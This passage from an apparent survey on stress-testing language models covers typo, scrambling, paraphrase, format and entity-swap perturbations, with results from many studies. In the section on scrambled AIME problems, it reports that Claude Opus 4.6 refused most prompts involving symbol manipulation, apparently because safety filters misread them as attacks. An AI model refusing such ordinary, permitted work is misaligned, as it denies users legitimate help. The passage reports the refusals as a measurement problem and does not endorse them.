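To explain the drops, Zhu and colleagues measured how much attention the open-weight models gave to pieces of misspelt words. In each layer of a language model, a token takes in information from the tokens before it, and attention weights, which add up to one, determine how much comes from each. With 30% of words swapped, the pieces received 53% of the attention in Qwen3.5-9B and 17% in Llama-3.1-8B, while filler phrases never received more than 2.5%. In one GSM8K problem, key errors lengthened the question from 48 to 63 tokens, and the pieces received 67% of the attention. The answer changed from 14, which was correct, to 4, a number copied from the question.

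The amount of diverted attention does not by itself explain the failures. In Llama-3.1-8B, typos diverted more attention on BoolQ than on GSM8K but did far less harm on BoolQ. To separate the effects of attention and content, the researchers ran the model on the seed and recorded its attention pattern and the lists of numbers that represent the seed's tokens. They then put one or both into a run on the mutant.

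Swaps had lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems by 34 percentage points. Restoring the tokens' content recovered 56% of that loss, and restoring both content and attention recovered 71%. Restoring attention alone lowered accuracy by a further 14 points because it made the model focus more on damaged words. Restoring both also helped Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, but the result for Qwen3.5-9B was inconclusive. On this evidence, damaged content matters at least as much as "attention diversion".

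A simpler explanation for the lower scores could be that typos make questions longer. Zhu and colleagues tested this on 500 GSM8K problems with Llama-3.1-8B, but the result is less clear than they suggest. The model scored 66.2% when neutral padding lengthened the questions to an average of 62 tokens and 64.2% when key errors lengthened them to the same average, a gap of ten problems. It scored 68.2% with swaps, which broke up the words just as much as key errors. Yet in the main experiment, swaps at the same nominal severity had cut the same model's score from 69.8% to 42.0%. Better evidence against the length explanation is that filler was harmless for all four models on all four benchmarks.

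Broken tokens are not always harmful, either. Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model, solved 95% of a set of GSM8K seeds. It still solved 93% after the researchers added errors typical of scanned text to 20% of the words, although these errors broke up more words than any other operator tested. With swaps in 10% of the words, it solved 79%. Zhu and colleagues infer that the model handles fragments that were common in its training data and fails on unfamiliar ones.

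### When the typo hits a number

Some of the GSM8K mutants are probably invalid. A swap can turn 48 into 84, and the altered problem usually has a different answer, but nothing in the text reveals the change. Among 237 cases in which a model had solved the seed, swaps changed the model's answer in 77% of those where they hit a number and 33% of the others. Zhu and colleagues observe that nobody could recover the original number from the mutant, but they count the resulting errors as a failure of robustness.

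This may also explain an odd pattern in GPT-5.4's scores. With reasoning off, swaps lowered its score by 15 points on GSM8K, but by only one on BoolQ and none on HellaSwag. Golsefid's typing errors in similar problems had to pass automatic checks, and they brought only one of four models to its Collapse Point. But the 33% flip rate where no number was changed suggests that small models, at least, are still fragile once the invalid mutants are removed.

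Zhu and colleagues conclude more broadly that a typo does most harm when it lands on something the question states only once, whether or not that is a number. In a separate test on mathematics problems padded with an irrelevant sentence, swaps in the relevant part lowered scores by 21 points, compared with 2.5 points for swaps in the irrelevant sentence.

Correcting the text first does not reliably restore accuracy. A spell-checker recovered 30% of the accuracy that Llama-3.1-8B had lost to key errors on BoolQ, but it lowered accuracy further after swaps because it sometimes replaced a misspelt word with the wrong dictionary word. When the model rewrote the text itself before answering, its BoolQ accuracy fell from 73% to 13% because it also changed parts of the passage that the question depended on.

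### Scrambled text with the rule supplied

A tester can avoid invalid mutants by using operators that lose no information. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) applied 13 such operators to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. Different operators add double negatives, rename terms, interleave two problems, reverse words or sentences, or lay the text out in a grid. For each operator, the researchers confirmed that a program could restore the original problem exactly.

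The two "snake" operators show how much the layout matters. With dots for spaces, the horizontal version writes "find the sum" from left to right, then right to left, then left to right again:

- find
- eht.
- .sum

The vertical version runs down the first column, up the second and down the third:

- fe.
- ihs
- ntu
- d.m

For every operator except the double negatives, Golikov and colleagues used a prompt that described the change in plain English and instructed the model to restore the problem before solving it. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can carry out a decoding procedure and then do hard mathematics, not whether it can make sense of damaged text without help, as a typo test does.

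Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell by 52% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, mainly because the model refused most prompts that involved manipulating symbols. These refusals leave open whether it could have solved the problems. Golikov and colleagues suspect that the model's safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attack, though they did not test this.

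Open-weight reasoning models lost up to 54% on average. They handled renamed terms fairly well and did worst on words with separated letters. Separating the letters breaks up a word's tokens far more than a typo does. Qwen3-30B scored zero when the researchers interleaved two problems letter by letter. On the 2024 problems, it scored 16% with the horizontal snake and about 1% with the vertical one, while Gemini scored 99% and 65%.

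Part of this gap may come from the 32,000-token limit on answers, because the researchers scored any attempt that reached it as a failure. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B averaged 27,000 tokens on problems written around the edge of a rectangle and solved none, so many of its attempts probably reached the limit.

GPT-5.4 thus handled thoroughly scrambled competition problems better than school arithmetic problems with a few swapped letters. The experiments used different reasoning settings, but the most likely reason is that the scrambled problems kept all their information and came with instructions, whereas the model was not warned about the typos, which sometimes made a number impossible to recover.

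### Does size help?

Two recent studies seem to disagree about whether larger models tolerate typos better. Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, found no clear relation between size and robustness among 12 open-weight models. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, reports that robustness improves steadily with size. Delaunay tested decision models, a new type that returns a probability for each permitted answer in a single step and writes no text.

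| | Kodavali and Singh | Delaunay |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the typo test | 12, with 1 to 14 billion parameters | 6, with 0.4 to 9 billion parameters |
| Tasks | Exam questions and reasoning about stories | Relations between two sentences, and emergency triage |
| Severity | 10%, 30% and 50% of words in the question | 20% of longer content words, never "not" or "no" |
| Inputs | Four benchmarks, the largest with thousands of questions | 450 |
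| Measure | Accuracy drop | Changed answers, as a share of all inputs |
| Smaller model | 5.5 points (1 billion, 50% typos) | 16.0% (0.8 billion) |
| Larger model | 6.8 points (14 billion, 50% typos) | 6.0% (9 billion) |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the loss is measured. The drops of 5.5 and 6.8 points are on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, where guessing scores 25%. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, scored 46.0% on the seeds, only 21 points above guessing, so its 5.5-point drop was about a quarter of that margin. The largest, Microsoft's phi-4, scored 76.9%, and its 6.8-point drop was about an eighth of its margin. Even so, the drops vary irregularly with size across the 12 models. Phi-3.5-mini, with about four billion parameters, lost 10.6 points, whereas a two-billion-parameter Gemma model lost 4.6.

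Two of the other benchmarks provide little evidence about the effect of typos. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, most of the models scored close to the guessing rate, so typos could not lower their accuracy much. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, guessing should score at least 10%, but Gemma-2-2B scored 7.4% on the clean seed questions and 22.2% with typos in 10% of words. Kodavali and Singh treat this as robustness, but a score below guessing on clean text points to a fault in the baseline run.

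Delaunay's trend has exceptions too. The smallest model, with 0.4 billion parameters, changed only 7.8% of its answers, and a second nine-billion-parameter model changed 10.4%. These models differ in design and training as well as size, so the fairest comparison is between two Together AI models built on the same Qwen3.5 family. The version with 0.8 billion parameters changed 16.0% of its answers (72 of 450) and the version with four billion changed 8.0% (36 of 450), a difference too large to be chance. The further fall to 6.0% is a difference of nine inputs and could easily be chance.

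The attention-diversion study had similar results. On GSM8K at 10% severity, key errors lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 18 points and swaps lowered it by 28. Llama-3.3-70B lost 1 point and 13 points respectively, although it was tested on only 100 problems. Size therefore seems to help within a model family, but it is a poor predictor of robustness across models from different developers.

The task can matter more than either. In Delaunay's test, a 20% typo rate changed 28% of the 0.8-billion-parameter model's answers on sentence pairs designed to expose superficial reading, but only 3% on triage notes. Delaunay attributes the difference to the notes containing several symptoms that point to the same decision, so a typo that obscures one can leave another readable.

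### Languages other than English

Zhu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.3-70B on 100 primary-school mathematics problems in Chinese. Accuracy was 94% on the seeds, 95% with filler, 81% with swapped characters and 64% with "keyboard" errors. The last result is weak evidence about real typing, because the operator replaced a character with one close to it in Unicode, the standard numbering of written characters, and the two usually differ in meaning and sound. People who type Chinese by pronunciation are more likely to pick a wrong character that sounds the same. A Chinese character also carries far more meaning than a letter, so replacing one is closer to replacing an English word.

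The older translation experiments suggest that remedies, too, depend on the language. Belinkov and Bisk ran texts with natural errors through Google's spell-checker before using Google Translate. BLEU rose from 18.6 to 25.0 for German and from 16.7 to 21.4 for French, but fell from 12.3 to 11.2 for Czech. Czech has many word endings, so the spell-checker had a long list of candidates for each error. Karpukhin and colleagues trained on synthetic errors, which recovered about half of the loss in German and only a fifth in Czech.

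## Paraphrases and changes of format

A paraphrase replaces correct words with other correct words, so unlike a typo, it can produce a mutant that looks as natural as the seed. A change of format keeps the wording but alters what surrounds it, such as the colon after "Answer" or the character between two examples. In both cases, the model's answer should stay the same.

### Four ways to reword a question

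Take the question "What color is the tray?", asked about a photograph. The table gives a made-up result for each of the usual methods.

| Method | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Template | Which color is the tray? |
| Translation there and back | What is the colour of the tray? |
| Controlled syntax | The tray is what color? |
| Language model | Could you tell me the tray's color? |

A template is a pattern with a gap, such as "Which color is the ...?", that a person writes and a program fills in. The results are predictable, but somebody has to write every pattern. Translating the question into another language and back needs no patterns, because the second translation often uses different words, but the sentence structure changes less reliably. *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018) found that 28.7% of sentences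 translated into Czech and back kept the same overall structure.

Iyyer and colleagues trained a network to paraphrase a sentence using a requested grammatical structure. They took a large collection of matching Czech and English sentences and translated the Czech half into English, which gave over 50 million pairs of English sentences with roughly the same meaning. A parser labelled the grammatical structure of these sentences. The network learned to write the second sentence of each pair, given the first sentence and the second one's structure. A user only has to name the top levels of the structure, such as "noun phrase, then verb phrase" for "She drove home", and another network fills in the rest.

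Researchers now mostly use language models to write paraphrases. This is cheap enough that *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) could request five rewordings of each of 53,966 benchmark questions from GPT-4o mini, for a total of about 270,000 mutants, far more than a research team could read.

### Checking that the meaning is the same

The simplest checks are mechanical. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) accepts a reworded mathematics problem only if it contains exactly the same numbers as the original, and otherwise asks the model to try again. This check catches a changed number but misses a change in meaning that leaves the numbers intact, such as a dropped "not".

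A judge can check whether a paraphrase keeps the full meaning of the original. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used Gemini 3.8 Flash to reword 285 questions about whether to attend first to a living being or to an object, and kept the 262 rewordings that neither of two judges rejected. In one, "Which would you deal with first, and why?" became "Which would you attend to first, and what is your reasoning?"

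A judge will also approve a mutant that hardly differs from its seed and so tests very little. Tran therefore reports edit distance, a count of changed characters relative to length, alongside the judge's verdict. Judges also make mistakes. Tran's judge accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France", which is almost certainly a different question.

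Human checking is slower, but it suggests how many bad paraphrases would otherwise go unnoticed. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) had a person read about 5,000 instructions reworded by GPT-3.5. The person rejected 10% of those for one benchmark and 16% for another.

### From single failures to rules

The early studies used paraphrases to find failures. Iyyer and colleagues tested a model that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, rewriting each sentence in ten randomly chosen structures. For 41.8% of the sentences, the model labelled the original correctly and at least one paraphrase wrongly. The figure was only 20.2% when the ten paraphrases were made by translating the sentence into another language and back. The model's label changed, for example, when "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" was reordered as "in watching the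 child suffer, there is no pleasure". Not every failure was real, because crowd workers agreed with the original sentence's label on only 77.1% of a sample of the failing paraphrases.

A long list of failures does not tell a developer what to fix. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, written two years before CheckList, turned individual failures into general rules. The tray question is one of theirs. A program that answers questions about pictures said the tray was pink, but said green when the question used "colour" or began with "Which". Their method has five steps:

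1. Translate each correctly answered question into Portuguese or French and back, and keep the rewordings that change the program's answer.
2. Find the shortest stretch of words that differs. Between "What color is the tray?" and "Which color is the tray?", it is "What" → "Which".
3. Propose variants of the rule by adding neighbouring words or replacing a word with its part of speech, such as "What color" → "Which color" and "What [noun]" → "Which [noun]".
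4. Apply every candidate to many other questions, and discard those that change the meaning more than 10% of the time. The bare rule "What" → "Which" fails here, because it turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?"
5. Choose a small set of rules that cause many failures with little overlap, and let a person accept or reject each one.

Steps 1 and 4 need an automatic measure of whether two sentences mean the same. If P(x′|x) is the probability that translation there and back turns sentence x into x′, the score is

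S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x))

The division is necessary because when a sentence has many good paraphrases, the probability is split among them, and each would otherwise score lower than the only good paraphrase of another sentence. Ribeiro and colleagues used crowd workers' judgements to set the passing score at 0.0008.

On the picture questions, the flip rate was 3.9% for changing "What [noun]" to "Which [noun]" and 2.2% for changing "color" to "colour". Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no training question began with "Which", and suspect that the training data used mostly American spelling. Adding a second question mark flipped 3% of the correct answers from a program that answers questions about a passage. Its answer to "How long is the Rhine?", for example, changed from 1,230 km to "more than 1,050,000".

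Ribeiro and colleagues also asked 26 people with training in machine learning or language processing to write their own rules. On the picture questions, these rules flipped 3.0% of correct answers, while the automatic rules that the same people accepted flipped 14.2%. But the participants accepted fewer than nine of every 20 automatic rules for that task, so the translation score was a poor substitute for human judgement.

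### Separators, capitals and spacing

Language models introduced a new source of variation, the layout of the prompt, in which testers often put an instruction and a few solved examples before the question. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) presents a grammar that generates equivalent layouts. The grammar varies the capitalization of labels such as "Passage" and "Answer", the separator after each label, the spacing between fields, and the numbering of options, but never the labels' wording.

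They tried ten random formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They measured the spread, the accuracy with the best format minus the accuracy with the worst. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. They searched 320 formats for GPT-3.5, with a method that uses most of its runs on the formats that look best or worst so far. Its median spread was 6.4 points and its largest was 56.

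Using one good format for every model does not avoid the problem, because a format that suits one model may not suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, the other had a 14% chance of leading by at least two points in a different format.

### Many wordings of one instruction

Mizrahi and colleagues reworded the instructions for 25 tasks and tested up to 16 open-weight models on them. They used roughly 200 rewordings per task that had passed a human check, and ran each one on 100 examples. On 15 of the 25 tasks, they found two wordings that produced largely opposite rankings of the models. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first of 11 with one wording and ninth with another.

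Changing one word of an instruction could greatly raise or lower a model's success rate. Flan-T5-XL succeeded 19% of the time with the instruction "Write a word that excludes the letter", followed by a letter, and 81% of the time when "lacks" replaced "excludes". The same edit lowered the smaller Flan-T5-large's success rate from 54% to 12%. GPT-3.5's fell from 81% to 42% when a similar instruction asked for a "term" rather than a "word".

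Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the best way to summarize a model's scores across different wordings of an instruction depends on the purpose. A company that will use one fixed instruction can search for the best wording, so it should compare models by their maximum score, while a developer describing a model in general should report the average. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B scored 74% with its best wording and 17% on average.

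### The worst of eleven prompts

Ordinary users type one request, in one wording, without separating a fixed instruction from an input. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) therefore tests paraphrases of whole requests. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request, and people corrected any that were unnatural or had changed the meaning. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as the judge, then estimated how likely each answer was to beat GPT-4 Turbo's own answer, so a score of 50 means the two were judged equally good.

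The "worst" column in the table shows the average, over all requests, of each request's lowest score among its eleven wordings. The "best" column shows the same average for the highest scores.

| Model | Original wording | Average of eleven | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 17.5 | 20.0 | 5.4 | 39.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 24.6 | 21.8 | 4.2 | 45.3 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 29.6 | 31.0 | 8.7 | 62.4 |
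| Llama-2-70B | 32.2 | 29.2 | 9.4 | 54.9 |

For Llama-2-70B, the best and worst wordings scored 45 points apart, but the average wording scored only three points below the original. ChatGPT scored slightly higher on the average wording than on the original. Rewording therefore made individual answers much better or worse but had little effect on the overall score. Some of the 45-point gap would appear even if a tester sent the same prompt eleven times, because both the answers and the judge's verdicts can vary.

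The worst wording for one model was rarely the worst for another. Almost no wording was the worst for all seven models in the study, and even within the Llama family the worst wordings overlapped by only 2%. Advice on phrasing that works for one model may be useless for another.

### What has changed in newer models

Models from 2024 were still sensitive to format. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 punctuation marks and symbols as the separator between solved examples in a prompt, changing nothing else. Accuracy on the MMLU exam varied by 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 29 points for Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o ranged from 33.0% with a question mark to 78.6% with an "@", but the question mark was an outlier. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% over the 30 characters with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, which would fall to just under six without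 the question mark. A larger Llama model was no steadier than the small one. Naming the separator in the prompt often helped.

The end of a prompt can matter even more. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) tested a seven-billion-parameter model on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and added harmless characters after each problem. The model solved between 0% and 34% of the problems, depending on the ending, and two line breaks were among the endings that brought the share close to zero.

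Larger commercial models seem to have become less sensitive to changes of format. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) added quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around questions from six benchmarks. The most harmful of these changes lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by an average of 21.6 points, but Claude Opus 4.5's by only 1.9 and GPT-5's by only 0.8. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the reported sensitivity to scoring programs that reject correct answers in an unexpected form, so better scoring also shrinks the older figures.

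Recent tests with paraphrases also found small changes. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, the reworded questions produced no statistically reliable shift in any of four models. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests whether chatbots misuse what they remember about a user, reworded 50 items. On one type of misuse, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's failure rate went from 36% to 34% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 68% to 76%, net differences of one and four items. *Magenta* (2026) reworded the problems of AIME 2026, the latest edition of the school mathematics competition. K2-Horizon-375B's score fell from 90.0% to 86.7%, and that of a related seven-billion-parameter model from 80% to 70%. The competition has 30 problems, so these are net losses of one and three problems.

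These figures are not directly comparable with Cao and colleagues' 45 points, so they don't show that wording has stopped mattering. The recent studies compare average scores, usually with one paraphrase per question, whereas the older ones reported the gap between the best and worst of many wordings. By the newer measure, Llama-2-70B lost only three points. *Say It Another Way* (2025) likewise found that Gemma-3-12B, a fairly small open-weight model, went from 56.7% on MMLU to between 54.3% and 55.5% on paraphrased questions. A small average drop is therefore nothing new. Showing that the worst case has improved would require testing a current model on ten or more checked wordings of each question.

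The way test questions are selected can exaggerate how sensitive models are to paraphrasing. *RoParQ* (2025) used Gemini and Claude to reword exam questions, then kept only the questions that another model answered reliably in some wordings but not in others. This is a sensible way to collect hard cases, but a high failure rate on them is weak evidence of how often paraphrasing ordinary questions causes errors.

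### Are model-written paraphrases too easy?

A language model asked to reword a question usually returns clear, well-edited prose, whereas people often leave out words, use slang or assume that the reader knows the context. If the rewording makes some questions easier, gains on those can hide losses on others, and a small drop in accuracy is then weak evidence that the tested model would cope with the way people write. Romanou and colleagues raise this possibility after finding that GPT-4o's paraphrases lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points and GPT-5's by 5.7. They add that models may do better on text written by models.

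Some paraphrases also change too little. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that certain Qwen3 models tend to return near-copies. In contrast, a paraphraser trained to find failures flipped 4.5% to 9.9% of GPT-5's correct answers with a single rewording. Validity checks add to the problem, because strict instructions to keep every detail in its original order leave less room for variety. Iyyer and colleagues' results suggest that variety matters, since changing the sentence structure caused failures on twice as many film reviews as translation did, and crowd workers judged a larger share of those failures valid.

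Model-written paraphrases are not always easy, though. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) used two seven-billion-parameter models both to reword science questions and to answer them, and accuracy still fell. Small models may write worse paraphrases than large ones, so flawed questions could explain part of the drop.

Using several paraphrasers helps only a little in ruling out effects of the paraphraser's style. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reworded the answer options of multiple-choice questions with Claude, then repeated the work with Gemini 3.5 Pro and GPT-5 and found the same pattern. This rules out a quirk of Claude's style as the explanation, but the pattern could still come from a tidiness that all three models share.

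Mizrahi and colleagues repeated their analysis of model-written instructions on 14 tasks for which another research group had written seven to 12 instructions by hand. They measured how similar the model rankings were across wordings, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Agreement ranged from 0.32 to 0.91 with the handwritten instructions and from 0.27 to 0.87 with the model-written ones. The handwritten instructions therefore changed the rankings about as much as the model-written ones, although the tasks differed and the measure does not show which kind is harder to answer.

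Ribeiro and colleagues compared crowd workers with a program that paraphrased text by translating it into another language and back, using the same seeds for both. The workers had ten attempts to reword a correctly answered question so that the answer changed but the meaning didn't, and they saw the result of each attempt. They succeeded in 34% of cases on the picture questions and 25% on film reviews, while the program succeeded in 36% and 26%. By this test, the automatic paraphrases were no easier for the models than the human ones. However, the workers were trying to cause errors rather than writing as they normally would, and the program was a 2018 translator, not a modern language model.

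The workers and the program also found different failures, and in about a third of the cases only one of them succeeded. The workers' successful rewordings changed an average of 18 characters in a picture question and 43 in a review sentence, compared with six and nine for the program. For example, the program replaced "kind of meat" with "sort of meat", while a worker looked at the photograph and expanded "How many suitcases?" to "How many suitcases are sitting on the shelf?"

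## Swapping names, places, products and numbers

An entity swap changes a fact in a text but, unlike a paraphrase, keeps the rest of the wording. For example, Paris becomes Lyon, or 31 building blocks become 70. The swap tests whether a model uses the text it receives or relies on names and numbers that were common in its training data.

### How to make a swap

1. Find the entities in the text and label each with a type, such as person, city or country. A program called a named-entity recognizer usually does this.
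2. Draw a replacement of the same type from a list.
3. Replace every mention in the passage, the question and the answer key with the same new name.
4. Repair the grammar, including plurals, "a" and "an", and any pronouns that no longer fit.
5. Work out the answer again if it depends on the swapped item.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (Siro and Ajayi, 2023) illustrates its swapping program with a sentence about the Normans. The table shortens the example and adds a question, and its last row is made up.

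| Version | Passage | Question | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | The Normans gave their name to Normandy, a region in France. | In what country is Normandy? | France |
| False | The Aremus gave their name to Nairobi, a region in Nigeria. | In what country is Nairobi? | Nigeria |
| Unanswerable | The Aremus gave their name to Nairobi, a region in Nigeria. | In what country is Normandy? | Nigeria |
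| Invented names | The Tovans gave their name to Tovany, a region in Keldria. | In what country is Tovany? | Keldria |

Nairobi is the capital of Kenya, so a model that answers "Kenya" to the second version gives the correct real-world answer but not the one in the passage. In the third version, the swap changed the passage but not the question, so the passage no longer contains the answer. Invented names avoid both problems, but their unfamiliarity may make the text harder for the model to follow.

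A replacement number must be of the right type and also agree with the other numbers in the passage. If a passage reports fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers must also add up. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) uses rules to enforce this in 100 Wikipedia introductions, and also to keep dates in order and lifespans plausible. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the rules, questions and answers. People then spent about two hours checking each document and corrected almost half of the questions and answers.

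### Three studies of renaming, 2020 to 2023

*What's in a Name?* (2020) measured how much replacing a name could change the output of models built on BERT. For each input, a program tried 50 random replacements for the name and kept the ones with the best and worst results. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the last column gives the share of inputs for which no replacement changed the output.

| Task | Names replaced | Seeds | Worst | Best | Output unchanged |
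|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether two sentences mean the same | Companies | 84.8 | 79.9 | 90.0 | 87% |
| Correcting grammar | People | 50.9 | 36.5 | 58.3 | 75% |
| Correcting grammar | Countries | 47.9 | 32.1 | 51.5 | 63% |
| Finding all mentions of the same person | People | 76.5 | 60.9 | 87.9 | 13% |

The 13% looks worse than it is, because each input for that task was a long document, and one changed group of mentions was enough for the whole document to count as changed. On average, two groups changed. When the name Chris Hill was replaced with Sam Rusnock in one document, the model grouped Rusnock with Speaker Gingrich, a different man. The grammar corrector deleted the name "Injuin", perhaps because its tokenizer split it into "In" and "juin" and the model treated "In" as a stray preposition.

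Performance barely fell on reading comprehension, in which a model picks out the words in a passage that answer a question. On SQuAD, a set of questions that people wrote about Wikipedia passages, replacing people's names lowered the score from 82.0 to 81.9, although the test used only ten names per question.

Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, found that this stability depends on the dataset. They replaced the name of the person, organization or place that was the answer with a name from elsewhere in the same test, a real name from a public database, or random letters such as "Uqlcs". The table gives the percentage of questions that BERT answered exactly right.

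| Dataset | Who matched answers to passages | Seeds | Names from the same test | Database names | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | People | 81.2 | 78.7 | 78.8 | 76.9 |
| Natural Questions | People | 64.4 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 59.0 |
| HotpotQA | People | 60.0 | 56.8 | 54.9 | 49.5 |
| SearchQA | A program | 69.5 | 53.6 | 50.2 | 23.6 |
| TriviaQA | A program | 73.4 | 59.0 | 50.4 | 25.4 |

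For the last two datasets, a program paired each trivia question with web text that contained the answer, whether or not the text supported that answer. Yan and colleagues suggest that a model trained on such pairs can't learn to look for evidence in the text, so it learns facts about names, for example that Jack Higgins is a British author.

The same flaw probably makes some of the mutants invalid. If the passage never says that Higgins is British or an author, the name is the only clue, and no reader could answer the question without it. The quality check covered only whether the program had found and replaced names correctly. In samples of 30 per type of entity, each of these two steps succeeded between 87% and 97% of the time. If the errors were independent, roughly 10% to 19% of mutants would have a fault.

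Scores fell most when place names were swapped. On TriviaQA, replacing names with others from a database cut BERT's score from 76.4 to 40.1 for places and from 73.6 to 54.6 for people. When the replacements were random letters, the score fell much less for SpanBERT, a variant trained to fill in gaps of several words. The 2020 study found no such advantage on the tasks it tested, so training that helps with one task may not help with another.

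Siro and Ajayi swapped in the names of African people, places and organizations, because about 90% of the most frequent cities and countries in SQuAD 2.0 were in Europe or the Americas. SQuAD 2.0 adds questions that the passage does not answer, which the model should decline to answer. Model performance dropped slightly after the swaps.

| Model | Large version: seeds | Large version: mutants | Base version: seeds | Base version: mutants |
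|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 88.1 | 84.1 | 83.8 | 80.3 |
| RoBERTa | 85.1 | 81.6 | 80.4 | 78.1 |
| BERT | 80.8 | 79.3 | 75.6 | 74.4 |

In Siro and Ajayi's figures, each large model lost more than its base version, although they conclude that large models suffer less. The averages also hide most of the damage, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. BERT-large fell from 79.4 to 71.5 on questions with an answer and rose from 82.3 to 87.1 on questions without one. It declined to answer more often when the names were unfamiliar, which is right only when a question has no answer. The study cannot show whether the names' African origin mattered or only their rarity, because it had no comparison set of equally rare European names.

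### Reading or remembering

Researchers in the renaming studies tried to keep the question answerable from the passage. Others use a swap to contradict a fact that the model has probably learned. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917, changed Germany to Taiwan, and asked whom the United States fought in the First World War. The expected answer was Taiwan, but the model still answered Germany.

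Using only questions that the model had answered correctly before the swap, they calculated a memorization ratio:

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of answers that give the original name and p_s is the share that give the substitute. M excludes all other answers, which were common. If a model gives the original name 15 times, the substitute 45 times and something else 40 times, M is 25%, even though the model followed the passage in only 45% of cases.

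For T5, a language model trained on Natural Questions, the ratio was 27% on new questions whose answers also occurred in the training data, but only 1.5% on questions whose answers did not. For answers that occurred in the training data, the ratio rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion. Adding swapped passages to the training data cut the 27% ratio to 2%.

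Current models mostly follow the passage, at least in a simple test. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) placed one false sentence, such as a wrong name for a film's director, before each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models first answered from memory and then received the sentence as a "new source", the figures fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. Models gave up well-known facts less readily than obscure ones.

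Instructions had an even larger effect. When the prompt asked for the model's own knowledge, the five models in the study followed the false sentence between 6% and 71% of the time. Following the supplied text is correct when someone asks what a contract says, but not when someone asks who directed a film and the text is a web page with the wrong name. A tester therefore has to state which source the model should follow before counting failures.

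Jeripity Venkata attributes the older models' tendency to keep giving the original answer partly to the swaps, because the rest of an edited passage still fits the original name. A careful reader might suspect a misprint in a passage about a war with Taiwan in April 1917. In a test by Longpre and colleagues, people identified the intended answer in 82% of similar swapped passages and 91% of the originals.

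Tighidet and colleagues avoid the conflict by replacing every name, date and number in a document with invented ones. They made ten fictitious versions of each document and tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. All nine did worse on reasoning questions when the answer changed with the swap, but they rarely gave the real-world answer. So familiar content seems to help models in some way other than letting them recall the answer.

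It is less clear that real names help with reasoning in particular. With invented names, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B lost 7.0 points both on the reasoning questions and on questions whose answer it only had to copy from the text. Invented names may simply be harder to keep track of.

### Drug names and people's names

Some swaps replace a name with another name for the same thing. Patients often say Advil where an exam question says ibuprofen, but the right answer doesn't change. In the 2024 RABBITS study, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues swapped brand and generic drug names in two sets of medical exam questions, and physicians checked the pairs. Accuracy generally fell by 1% to 10%. The researchers suggest that the models' training data contained some of the test questions, which would favour the original wording. Expert checking matters because one brand name can cover several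 products or mean different things in different countries.

Longpre and colleagues had tried the same kind of swap on general questions, for example by changing Saint Peter to Simon Peter in the passage. At least 15% of the time, the model's answer then matched neither name. In a small sample of these answers, 40% were not real errors, because the model had given another form of the correct name that the scoring program did not accept.

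Names can also signal a person's gender or ethnicity. *What's in a Name?* swapped women's names only for other women's names, so that pronouns would still fit. A test for unequal treatment deliberately changes the gender, for example by submitting the same job application under a man's name and a woman's name. The model should make the same decision for both. If its decisions differ systematically, it is treating equally qualified people differently.

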